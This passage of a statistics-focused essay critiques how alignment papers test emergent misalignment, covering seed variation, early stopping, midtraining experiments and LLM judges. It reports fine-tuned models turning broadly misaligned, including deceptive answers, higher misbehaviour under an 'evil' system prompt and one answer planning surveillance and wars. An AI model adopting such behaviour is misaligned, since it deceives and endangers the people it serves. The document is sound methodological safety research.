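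| Completions per copy | Largest observed difference that passes as safe | Chance that a checkpoint half a point worse passes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.98 | 83% |
| 240 | 0.54 | 55% |
| 720 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 7,200 | 0.10 | below 0.1% |

Under this rule, the easiest way to get a checkpoint declared safe is to sample fewer outputs. With enough outputs, hardly any checkpoint would pass, since even two copies trained on the same data with different seeds would differ measurably. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it, so that sampling more outputs helps a good checkpoint pass.

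The problem is worst for the models with few usable completions. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed as safe at step 36, near the end of training. If its standard error at that step was as large as the final model's, the insecure copy could have scored 1.7 points below the secure one and still passed. That gap is larger than the effect in Qwen3-235B, one of the two models with consistent misalignment.

Searching backwards for the latest pass adds to the bias. Suppose a run is equally misaligned at seven earlier checkpoints, and each test has 80% power. If the sampling errors are independent, at least one checkpoint will pass by chance 79% of the time. The rule then selects the latest checkpoint that passed, which will also tend to have more of the coding skill.

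Some of the results are too clear for this to explain. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, the delta stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. However, results were mixed when Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early-stopped models with system prompts meant to bring out misbehaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. With the evil prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained insecure one. On prompts that mentioned code, the early-stopped model did better than the secure copy. Qwen3-235B did much worse. With the malicious, evil and insecure prompts, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52–53% and far above the secure copy's 21–27%. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that early stopping may only have hidden the misalignment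 in this model.

The right stopping point also changed with the seed. Qwen3-235B had its safe checkpoint at step 24 in one run, with 97% of the coding skill, and at step 12 in the other, with 75%. A team that found step 24 in a trial run and then retrained with a new seed could stop too late. It would do better to monitor the run it plans to use. Its claim would then be about one trained model, so sampling more outputs from that model would be the right way to test it.

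*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for models that had learned the task equally well without the broad damage. They found no strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, which measured coding skill rather than loss, because skill may level off while the loss is still falling. Schreiber and Goldstein did measure loss when they fine-tuned the twelve models on reckless medical advice. On average, only 39% of the total drop in loss had occurred by the latest safe checkpoint, and none of these checkpoints had reached 90%.

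OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate for that model to 3% of the default. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points (p < 10⁻¹⁵), a reported 76.5% reduction in misalignment. The p-value comes from comparing sampled outputs, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. If GPT-4o's delta varies between seeds as much as the open models' pooled deltas do, new runs at the low learning rate might give anything from −0.5 to 1.6 points. The reduction could then be anywhere from a third to all of the original gap. It is probably real, but 76.5% is far too precise an estimate of its size.

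### Model size

Schreiber and Goldstein used the right unit for their claim that larger models are more susceptible. Size is a property of the model, so they averaged the seeds and correlated thirteen deltas, one for each open model and one for GPT-4o, with the number of parameters. Sampling more responses from each model would not increase this sample size. The correlation was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

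The deltas they list give a somewhat higher correlation, about 0.79 with the number of parameters or 0.75 with its logarithm. In one place they report GPT-4o's gap on this benchmark as 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 points rather than 2.38. Using the lower figure still gives a correlation of about 0.75 with the logarithm.

The thirteen models are also not all independent, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version share pretraining, as do several of the Llama and Qwen models. Averaging each group of models that share pretraining leaves roughly nine data points, with a logarithmic correlation of about 0.78 (p ≈ 0.01), so shared pretraining doesn't explain the result.

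Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the correlation might be due to DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or to differences between model families. Without those two models, the correlation is about 0.67 (p of about 0.03). Without the four models that have 200 billion parameters or more, it falls to 0.34 among the remaining nine (p of about 0.37). They note that the evidence comes mainly from the largest models and may reflect a threshold instead of a steady increase. They also chose the learning rate separately for each model, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

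Medical fine-tuning gave a stronger correlation of 0.90 across the twelve open models. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to insecure code, but it comes from the same models. If the large DeepSeek models are unusually fragile for a reason unrelated to size, they will look fragile on both datasets.

A second correlation has the wrong sample size. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). That p-value requires about 23 or 24 observations, so the analysis seems to count each model once per seed. But both runs start from the same model, so they have the same initial alignment. With twelve models, the same correlation would give p of about 0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein note that initial alignment doesn't predict the difference between insecure and secure training (r = −0.15), so well-aligned models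 may lose more from any fine-tuning.

Their other stated limitations are that they tested only one closed model and two training domains, and that comparing insecure with secure training can hide damage that secure training does on its own. They don't list using two seeds as a limitation.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, once each, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter model, Ministral-3-14B, changed the most, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the results are evidence against a steady increase with size but not against a threshold near 200 billion. After insecure-code training, their models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on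 the eight original questions, which fits the small deltas that Schreiber and Goldstein found below 200 billion parameters.

Domingues and colleagues compute their 95% intervals by resampling the test items, and they state that the intervals leave out variation between training seeds. Each model's score is an average over thirteen training runs, one per dataset, which reduces the effect of that variation. But scores in the middle of their ranking are close. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.197, with intervals that don't overlap. If a single run's score had a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.02 from training alone, and a new seed could easily reverse their order. Ministral-3-14B's lead, 0.565 against 0.306 for the next model, is far too large for a new seed to reverse.

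## What a single training run can establish

Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, as many alignment researchers do. This can be reasonable, both because another seed may take as much compute as another dataset or base model, which might be more informative, and because some claims need only one run. Let T be the true misalignment rate of a model trained with recipe A, where T varies with the seed, and let c be a rate high enough to worry about.

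- *This model misbehaves.* The one trained model has T above c.
- *The recipe can produce such a model.* Some seeds give T above c.
- *The recipe usually produces such a model.* Most seeds give T above c.
- *Recipe A causes more misbehaviour than recipe B.* The average T is higher under A than under B.

One run with many outputs can establish that this model misbehaves, and therefore that the recipe can produce such a model. It also provides a little evidence about how often that happens. If fewer than 1 in 20 seeds led to misbehaviour, a researcher who trained one model would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing it, so one misbehaving model is enough to reject rates that low at the 5% level. The same test doesn't rule out higher rates, whether 6% or 100%. Claims about what a recipe usually does, or which of two recipes is worse, need the between-run variance, which researchers have to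 measure or assume.

Even the weak lower limit of 1 in 20 is valid only if the researcher would have reported the run whatever it showed. A team that trains twenty models and writes up the most alarming one has a 64% chance of finding a failure that occurs in only 1 in 20 training runs.

A single well-behaved run is compatible, at the same 5% level, with a recipe that fails on up to 95% of seeds. Single runs are therefore better for finding failures than for ruling them out, which suits a lot of safety research.

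### A study with one seed in most conditions

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* that most of their results come from a single model per condition because testing a model on many episodes takes much less compute than retraining it. In alignment midtraining, developers train a base model on documents about how an AI should behave before they teach it to chat, hoping the documents will shape the model's behaviour in situations that later training doesn't cover.

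Their main experiment uses a fictional AI clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. One arm trains on *Charter* documents, which describe clerks who follow a set of fairness rules, another trains on *Coin* documents, which describe clerks who maximise profit, and a control arm trains only on ordinary text. Each model then gets chat training and 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the fair crew is always also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. The test uses voyages where the two motives conflict.

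The full results cover about 180 fine-tuned models, which come from nearly 50 midtrained ones. Each has one seed and about 3,000 test decisions. (The results table calls these decisions "runs", meaning voyages and not training runs.)

Compute time is a good reason not to repeat some of these training runs. In a second setting, where models learn an invented version of Python, one reinforcement learning run took about three and a half days on eight H200 processors (64 steps of about 80 minutes each). Compute time is a weaker reason for the last stage of the main experiment, which uses LoRA and fits on one processor for the Gemma models.

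### How much would runs have to differ?

When each arm has one run, we can calculate how large the between-run standard deviation σ would have to be to make the observed difference non-significant. If both arms have the same σ, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, so it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. The smallest σ that would make it non-significant is therefore the observed difference divided by 2.77. This assumes that variation between runs is roughly normal and that there are enough outputs to make sampling noise negligible.

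| Effect | Rates | Difference | σ needed to explain it away | Stage that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favour Coin (GLM-4.5-Air, Charter documents) | 90% → 13% Charter choices | 77 | 28 points | Fine-tuning |
| Replacing 2% with ones that favour Charter (GLM-4.5-Air, Coin documents) | 92% → 46% Coin choices | 46 | 17 points | Fine-tuning |
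| Charter documents instead of ordinary text, tested on rules absent from fine-tuning (GLM-4.5-Air) | 19% → 53% | 34 | 12 points | Midtraining |
| Removing worked examples from the Charter documents (Gemma-3-12B) | 65% → 37% | 28 | 10 points | Midtraining |
| Charter documents instead of ordinary text, tested on rules absent from fine-tuning (Gemma-3-27B) | 26% → 37% | 11 | 4 points | Midtraining |
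| Charter documents instead of ordinary text, after reinforcement learning without written reasoning (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | – | 8 | 3 points | Midtraining |

The fall from 90% to 13% is very hard to attribute to the seed. For the seed to explain it, runs of the same recipe would have to vary almost as much as if every rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely, which would give a standard deviation of 29 points.

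This calculation understates the role of chance if runs sometimes flip from one extreme to the other. Suppose that, whether or not the data contain the 2%, one model in ten ends up at 13% and the rest at 90%. The standard deviation is then only 23 points, but two runs will end up at opposite extremes 18% of the time. With this kind of all-or-nothing variation, a standard deviation of about 12 points would be enough to make chance a plausible explanation for the result.

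Baines and colleagues also ran this comparison on other models. Excluding the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, which midtraining never affected, they compared ambiguous fine-tuning with and without the 2% of Coin examples on 13 models trained on Charter documents. The share of Charter choices fell in all 13, whereas random flips would not all go in the same direction. It fell from 65% to 9% in one model and from 75% to 5% in another.

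The 11-point rise in Gemma-3-27B is much weaker evidence, even though it would look overwhelming in a test on sampled outputs. Baines and colleagues test 600 decisions for each of the two rules left out of fine-tuning, or 1,200 per arm, so an 11-point difference has a textbook z of nearly 6. But two Gemma models midtrained on the same documents could easily differ by 11 points if σ is 4 or more.

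Baines and colleagues use the 8-point difference after reinforcement learning to argue that midtraining matters less there than after supervised fine-tuning. This claim is even weaker. It compares two differences across four trained models, so the result has a standard deviation of 2σ and the divisor is 3.92. Their main text puts the effect after supervised fine-tuning at 34 points, but their full results table lists 40% against 20%, a difference of 20 points. For run-to-run variation to explain the contrast, σ would need to be about 7 points if the 34-point figure is right for this comparison, or about 3 if the 20-point figure is. The Charter model was also trained on 190 million tokens of documents, while its control had a 50-million-token budget, and new seeds wouldn't fix that mismatch.

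### Repeating only the last stage

Baines and colleagues repeated part of the training, running the final fine-tuning five times on Gemma-3-12B models midtrained at a dose of 16 million tokens. They plot the results but don't discuss the spread. They started from the same midtrained models each time, so they did not repeat midtraining or the chat training that followed it.

This is a split-plot design, and repeating the fine-tuning stage is appropriate for some of the claims. The fall from 90% to 13% comes from comparing two sets of fine-tuning examples on the same midtrained model, so repeated fine-tuning would measure the relevant variation, at least for that model. The comparison between Charter documents and ordinary text needs repeated midtraining.

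Suppose midtraining contributes a standard deviation of 5 points and fine-tuning contributes 3. The spread among five fine-tuning runs from the same parent reflects only the 3 points. A researcher who treated those runs as independent replicates would call any difference above about 4 points between Charter and control significant. The correct threshold is about 14 points, because averaging the five runs does not reduce the variation from midtraining.

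One result shows why the parent model matters. The software couldn't read 38% of the answers from a GLM-4.5-Air model that was midtrained on Coin documents and then fine-tuned with 2% Coin examples. No other model with that fine-tuning data exceeded 4%. Two sister models from the same parent had rates of 6% and 9%, so the fault may come from the midtraining run that all three share. However, a control model with a different parent reached 11%. Without a second midtraining run, we can't tell whether the recipe tends to damage the answer format or one model turned out badly.

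### Using neighbouring conditions as replicates

Baines and colleagues could reply that they used their computing budget to test different doses, model sizes and data mixtures, and that neighbouring conditions partly replicate one another. This is the best argument for their design. The table shows the share of Charter choices after ambiguous fine-tuning. Each entry comes from a separately trained model, and each control model was trained on as many tokens as the Charter model beside it.

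| Document tokens | Gemma-3-12B, Charter | Gemma-3-12B, control | Gemma-3-27B, Charter | Gemma-3-27B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 21% | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% | 29% | 48% | 40% |
| 19 million | 49% | 18% | 46% | 32% |
| 50 million | 65% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| 190 million | – | – | 75% | 43% |

In a straight-line fit of each Charter column against the logarithm of the dose, the rate rises by 26 points per tenfold increase for the 12B model (p of about 0.008) and by 18 points for the 27B model (p of about 0.09). Fitting a shared slope for both models gives 23 points (p of about 0.001). These tests use the trained model as the unit, so they support the claim that the recipe produces more Charter choices when it includes more Charter documents. No single pair of models in the table could show this as convincingly. The control columns show no such trend.

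The same table gives a rough estimate of σ. The control models never saw a Charter document, but their rates range from 18% to 29% at 12B and from 26% to 43% at 27B, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 7.7 points. The Charter models scatter around their fitted lines by 3.0 and 6.8 points. Pooling the four estimates gives a σ of about 6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 10.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The control models were trained on different amounts of ordinary text, which would inflate it, as would any curvature in the true dose curves. But the estimate also leaves out variation from new data, because all the models practised on the same examples and each smaller set of Charter documents is contained in the next larger one.

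If σ is also about 6 points for the other comparisons, the p-value is about 0.19 for the 11-point rise in Gemma-3-27B and about 0.35 for the 8-point difference after reinforcement learning. The 34-point rise in GLM-4.5-Air would be significant even if σ were 10 points. However, σ may be different for those measures. Among control models whose fine-tuning data all favoured Charter, the rates stayed between 95% and 98%. Models seem to vary most when the training data leave the choice open, as they do for the rules absent from fine-tuning.

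Comparing neighbouring conditions can also correct a conclusion drawn from one model. Baines and colleagues write in their abstract that a tiny fraction of conflicting data "erases the effects" of midtraining. This looks right for the Gemma-3 models, since Charter and control models end up at similar rates. But after the 2% of Coin examples, the three GLM-4.5-Air models with Charter documents still made the Charter choice 13%, 15% and 17% of the time, compared with 4% and 5% for the two controls (t-test, p ≈ 0.006). Some of the effect of midtraining therefore probably survived in the larger model, though the evidence is only suggestive because the doses differ and one Charter model and one control used an earlier version of the recipe.

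### Agreement across models and datasets

Consistent results from different base models can also replace repeated seeds, if the analysis counts models rather than outputs as replicates. Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce *Model Spec Midtraining*, a method that first trains a model on documents explaining why it should hold certain preferences. For example, the documents might say that the model likes cream cheese because it values affordability, or because it is pro-American. The model then trains on examples that show the preference without the reason. If the method works, these examples should strengthen the stated value more than they would without midtraining.

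Anthropic shows error bars over four training seeds in its account of this method, so repeating the training is possible in this area. The bars extend one standard error each way, and a 95% interval from four runs would be more than three times as wide.

Baines and colleagues instead used six base models with one seed each. They tested the extra effect of combining midtraining and fine-tuning for each model and value, and six of the twelve results were positive and clearly significant. The intervals for these tests don't include variation between training runs. If we treat the six base models as the observations, the average effect is 6.5 points for the pro-American value, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 12 points (p of about 0.04), and 5.4 points for affordability, with an interval of about −4 to 15 (p of about 0.22). Variation among the six models reflects differences in both seed and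 base model, so these intervals account for seed variation even though nobody repeated a run.

Baines and colleagues' work on a different part of the method includes true repeats. They retrained two models whose original weights were public and compared how often the retrained and original versions misbehaved in simulated agent tasks. Qwen3-32B misbehaved 10.9% of the time after retraining and 10.7% with the original weights. With midtraining, the rates for Qwen2.5-32B were 6% after retraining and 3.3% with the original weights. Without midtraining, they were 44% and 47.9%. This is a harder test than a new seed, because the team had to reconstruct the training code and some of the data.

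Two figures in the original paper give different misbehaviour rates for the midtrained Qwen2.5 model, about 50% in one and 5% in the other. A difference in seed isn't a plausible explanation for a 45-point gap, because the retrained model landed within 3 points of the original. The two figures probably differ in some other way.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also relies on agreement, this time across datasets. It fine-tuned one base model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads (small components that move information between words) by their contribution to misaligned behaviour. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. That overlap would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated, and one bad seed can't explain it. But all three models started from the same weights, and the ranking used answers written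 by the medical model, so some of the agreement could come from the shared weights and answers.

Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misalignment by 10.6, 42.8 and 31.5 points more than replacing random heads did. For each model, the interval from resampling prompts excludes zero, which supports the claim that these heads matter in that model. A test that treats the three models as three observations gives a p-value of about 0.10. The results agree in direction but are modest evidence about what such fine-tuning usually does.

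### Comparing a trained model with its original

*SHARD* reports one training run for each of seven models and lists 42 as the only seed. In its method, a model rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate need, improves its own answer accordingly, and then trains on the improved answers.

Their main comparison is between each trained model and the same model before training. Only the trained model varies with the seed, so the divisor is 1.96 instead of 2.77. A judge preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B's answers 89.7% of the time and the original's 9.1% of the time, a margin of 80.6 points. For the 95% interval around that margin to include zero, σ would have to be at least about 41 points. A σ that large is very unlikely, so one run is decent evidence that this recipe usually makes Llama-3.1-8B more helpful by the judge's standards.

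They also claim that training a model on its own improved answers is competitive with training it on a much larger model's answers, and sometimes better. Llama-3.1-8B won 83.4% of comparisons against the original when trained on the larger model's answers. The two training recipes differed by 6.3 points, but each was run only once, and a σ of 2.3 points would be enough to explain the difference.

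*SHARD* includes several significance tests, but they all reuse the same trained models. Some divide the prompts into three equal parts and run a t-test on the three results, which may look like three replicates. Others resample individual prompts. These tests show whether the result would hold for new prompts, and the resampled answers mentioned earlier show whether it would hold for new outputs. Testing whether it would hold for new training runs requires retraining the models.

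Agreement across models is weaker evidence here than in the midtraining study because five of the seven models clearly improved but the two Mistral models did not. This pattern suggests that model family matters, but with one run per model and only two Mistral models, part of the apparent family difference could be variation between runs.

### How common are single runs?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many alignment papers repeat their training. Practice varies even among similar experiments. Betley and colleagues used ten seeds for their main arm, Fraser and colleagues used five, and Schreiber and Goldstein used two, while *SHARD* and most of the midtraining study used one. Cost explains only some of this variation, since small LoRA runs are cheap. Researchers may also prefer to add a new model or dataset, which gives them another result to report, rather than a new seed,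 which mostly adds uncertainty to a result they already have.

Researchers can easily state the limits of single runs. Baines and colleagues note under several figures that the error bars come from a single seed. Readers then know that the bars describe the trained models, although they look the same as bars that include variation between runs.

### Models that exist only once

Sampled outputs are the right evidence for a developer deciding whether to release a large model that it has trained once, because users will interact only with that model, even if the same recipe would have produced a worse one with another seed.

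The recipe matters again when the developer retrains the model or uses the same safety training on its successor, because a good test result for the old weights doesn't automatically carry over to the new ones. If 20% of seeds produce an unsafe model, a developer whose first model passed still has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe one next time, so it has to test the new model from the beginning.

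A developer may also train five models and release the one with the best safety score. On average, that score will overstate the model's safety, because the developer chose the model partly for its luck on the test prompts. Testing the chosen model again on new prompts removes this bias without more training.

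## What repeating a run with new seeds leaves untested

Even a well-replicated study can get a different result with new prompts. Betley and colleagues' insecure GPT-4o models had a misalignment rate of 20% on the eight selected questions but only 6% on the 48 fixed in advance. Training more models would not have removed this difference, because the new models would have answered the same questions.

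A new seed leaves most of the experiment as it was:

- *The dataset*, usually several thousand examples that someone produced in one particular way.
- *The base model.*
- *The hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the rank of the adapter.
- *The prompts* that the trained models answer.
- *The judge*, with its instructions and thresholds.

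Ten seeds therefore support a claim about one recipe, as measured with one set of prompts and one judge.

### Fixed and random factors

Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim. The same eight questions are a fixed factor if the claim is about those questions, but a random factor if the claim is about how a model talks to the public, because they are then a sample from a larger set.

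Psychologists have argued about this distinction for decades. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* begins with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper, one saying that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other saying that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, but it needs an analysis that treats the words as a sample of nouns and verbs. Edmund Coleman complained in the 1960s that language researchers were generalizing without such an analysis, and in 1973 Herbert Clark named the error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

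The error produces false positives. Suppose people recognise nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but individual words differ with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. An experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The difference between the two lists' average times then has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds, because of which words she picked. Testing more volunteers measures this accidental difference more precisely, so with enough of them she will find a significant effect of word class that doesn't exist.

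In a fine-tuning experiment, the seeds correspond to the volunteers and the datasets to the word lists. Ten runs on a set of 6,000 insecure code examples and ten on a set of 6,000 secure ones can show convincingly that these two sets have different effects. To support a claim about insecure code in general, the experiment also needs other sets of insecure code.

The remedy is to include the second sample in the analysis. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, distinguishes repeated measurements of the same experience from measurements with different stimuli. It recommends modelling the stimuli as a second random variable if the conclusion should extend to new ones. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that become misaligned after reading harmful text in a prompt, without fine-tuning. It first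 averages the repeated answers to each question, so that extra outputs don't give a question more weight. It then resamples both the questions and the selections of harmful text to see how much the result varies.

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extends the complaint from words to everything else researchers want to generalise over, such as tasks and research sites. Psychologists routinely model their participants as a random sample, but few do the same for these other factors. Yarkoni argues that this omission can greatly inflate false-positive rates and leads to sweeping verbal conclusions with little connection to the statistics.

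Daniel Lakens, who reviewed the paper for the journal, published his critical review on his blog. Yarkoni (2020) answered him in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, whose title sums up his position. Two published replies criticize the paper's remedy more than its arithmetic. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) objects that nobody can define all the possible ways to measure a psychological concept, so there is no population to sample from. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that collecting more cases doesn't supply such a theory.

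Both objections apply to emergent misalignment. There is no complete list of narrow, harmful datasets, and the variation between datasets depends on which ones we include. The misalignment rates of the three bad-advice models in the circuit study had a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Adding insecure code would probably have widened that spread a lot, since Domingues and colleagues found an average rate of 0.00 after training their models on it.

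A theory might also predict more than a survey of datasets could. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that harmful examples make a model adopt a generally malicious persona. If so, insecure code should cause emergent misalignment when it suggests a malicious author, but not when it is written for a security class. Betley and colleagues found this pattern. The best test of the explanation is to predict results for datasets and models that nobody has tried, so a researcher who prefers theory to sampling still has to vary both.

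Yarkoni's basic point holds despite the objections. A researcher who can't say what population her dataset comes from has no statistical grounds for a claim about that population. She can still claim that training on these 6,000 examples made GPT-4o misaligned.

### Defects that every seed shares

Ten runs that agree on one test may also differ on others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently on stress tests, which use other kinds of input, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed may determine which model the pipeline returns. The researchers found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing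 and prediction from health records.

Repeating a run with new seeds may not reveal structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One classifier of skin lesions relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the training labels, so we should expect the model to learn to use it whatever the seed. Ten runs would agree with one another, and all ten could fail on patients without ink marks.

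Repeating a run with new seeds can reveal underspecification, because the runs behave differently, but it can't reveal a problem common to every run. If all ten insecure-code models are misaligned, the cause is probably something they share, such as the security holes, the way the examples are written, or some peculiarity of GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues' secure and educational arms help narrow this down.

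### Questions

Schreiber and Goldstein gave their insecure-code and secure-code GPT-4o models seven tests. The table shows how much worse the insecure model did on each.

| Test | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deception | 23.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | 19.5 |
| Machiavelli (choices in text games) | 13.8 |
| 240 unfinished sentences | 13.4 |
| Eight selected questions | 11.7 |
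| 48 questions fixed in advance | 6.5 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 1.0 |

Training on insecure code appears to do almost no harm when measured by StrongREJECT, but an alarming amount when measured by the deception test. The tests have different scales, so their gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the two sets of open-ended questions use the same kind of score.

The insecure model's average alignment score was nearly the same on both sets, at 84.1 for the eight selected questions and 83.4 for the other 48. The secure model, which was the control, scored 95.7 on the selected questions but only 89.9 on the others, so the gap between the models was larger on the selected questions. This was mainly because the selected questions gave the control little chance to do badly, while the other 48 include requests for medical advice or help with something illegal, to which even a normal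 model may give a mediocre answer.

Selecting questions after seeing the answers can show that a behaviour exists, but it is a bad way to estimate how common the behaviour is, since the researcher picks questions partly because they produced it.

The choice of test also affects which models seem vulnerable. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced truthfulness in 13 combinations of model and seed, and reduced alignment on the sentence test in 7. Only 5 of the 15 affected combinations showed both effects. Repeating the sentence test with more seeds would not have revealed the models that had only become less truthful.

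### Datasets and base models

Training on insecure code turned out to be a fairly weak way to cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the base model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code caused significant misalignment in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed, while reckless medical advice caused it in all twelve models. Insecure code had an average effect of almost exactly zero on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, yet the medical training made that model misaligned. When someone else trained it on insecure code in an informal experiment, it gave one alarming answer, in which it planned mass surveillance, censorship and wars, but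 a thousand more samples of the same prompt produced nothing as bad. A researcher who trained this model on insecure code with ten seeds could have wrongly concluded, with great confidence, that it resists emergent misalignment.

Chua and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B, which had a misalignment rate of 0% after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data.

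Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which is close to what the models learned from the medical data. On TruthfulQA, which overlaps less with medicine, only 7 of the 12 models got worse. Some of the difference between the two datasets may come from the choice of test questions, and repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't separate that effect from the effect of the training data.

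Even the line between harmful and harmless data is less clear than a single pair of datasets suggests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports fine-tuning on two datasets of real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. If good chemistry answers can do this, researchers who compare a model trained on bad answers with only the base model will blame the bad content for some damage that ordinary fine-tuning also does.

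### Judges

Rescoring the same answers with another judge isolates the judge's contribution. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post by jfpio, does this for a released model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The published misalignment rate for this recipe was about 21.5%. jfpio sampled 400 new answers and scored them with a later version of GPT-4o, because the version used in the original study was no longer available. The later version classed 39 of 396 answers as misaligned, or 9.85%. On the same answers, the rate was 5.75% with the open model GPT-OSS as judge and 0.5% with Llama-3.1-8B.

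Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Llama-3.1-8B cut the measured rate by a factor of about twenty, although the trained model and its answers stayed the same. Any plausible spread between seeds would matter little by comparison. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and probably a bad judge, but GPT-OSS is a reasonable choice, and switching to it still nearly halved the rate.

A judge that treats one arm's answers differently is a larger worry than a stricter judge that raises every arm's rate in the same proportion, since comparisons between arms would still hold in the second case. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a student project at Georgia Tech, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including fiction, customer support and database queries. The standard judge found misalignment in some of these models too, but when the students read the answers, many were merely out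 of place. The fiction model drifted into stories when asked serious questions, and other models replied in database code. One answer about electrical outlets was dangerous because the small model wasn't capable enough to answer correctly.

The students wanted to count only answers that suggest a general change of character, so they excluded bad advice on the training topic and answers that bring up that topic in response to an open question. For example, one of the eight selected questions comes from someone who wants to make a quick buck. A finance-trained model that responds by recommending a reckless investment has only done what it learned to do, so its answer is excluded. The students gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to ignore such cases, and the rates fell.

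Under their fix, the judge is told which arm each answer comes from and given different instructions for each arm, so its strictness may vary with the treatment. Using the same instructions for every answer, with a list of all the excluded behaviours, would avoid this.

jfpio also read 100 answers, chosen because they were close to the threshold or because the judges disagreed. GPT-4o was usually right when it called an answer misaligned, but it missed some that jfpio would have included. So one manual review suggests that the usual judge counts too many answers and the other that it counts too few. This isn't really a contradiction, because the reviews use different definitions and different models, and jfpio's was the work of one person.

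Jan Betley replied to the students that he had revised the original judge's instructions many times and checked by hand that they worked for GPT-4o. He thought their objection mattered less for whether emergent misalignment occurs, which someone can settle by reading the answers, than for comparisons of how much of it different models show. If the judge reports 15% when the true rate is 5%, there are still real cases, but an error of that size can easily reverse a ranking.

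Schreiber and Goldstein tested their judge by having GPT-4.1-mini score 100 of the same completions. The agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They report that both judges scored the insecure completions higher than the secure ones (the main judge's averages were 4.87 and 3.84), which is the opposite of what emergent misalignment would produce. The sample mixes models with and without the effect and deliberately balances high and low scores, so it can't be used to tell whether the delta for a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 would survive a change of judge. They leave that test to future work.

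### Training settings

Two datasets may have different effects because the model learned one of them more thoroughly. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment rose as training loss fell. A comparison of datasets at one learning rate and a fixed number of steps could therefore reflect how easy each dataset is to learn. New seeds at the same settings would not fix this. Comparing the datasets at several learning rates, or after the model has learned each to a similar degree, would be fairer.

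The same work's search for a less damaging learning schedule also shows how a small question set can make the training settings seem to matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score.

| Questions | Largest difference in alignment score (0–100) |
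|---|---|
| 24 from the original study | 16.1 |
| 24 about harmful behaviour | 14.4 |
| 50 about harmful behaviour | 9.1 |
| 100 about harmful behaviour | 4.1 |
| 320 about harmful behaviour | 1.5 |

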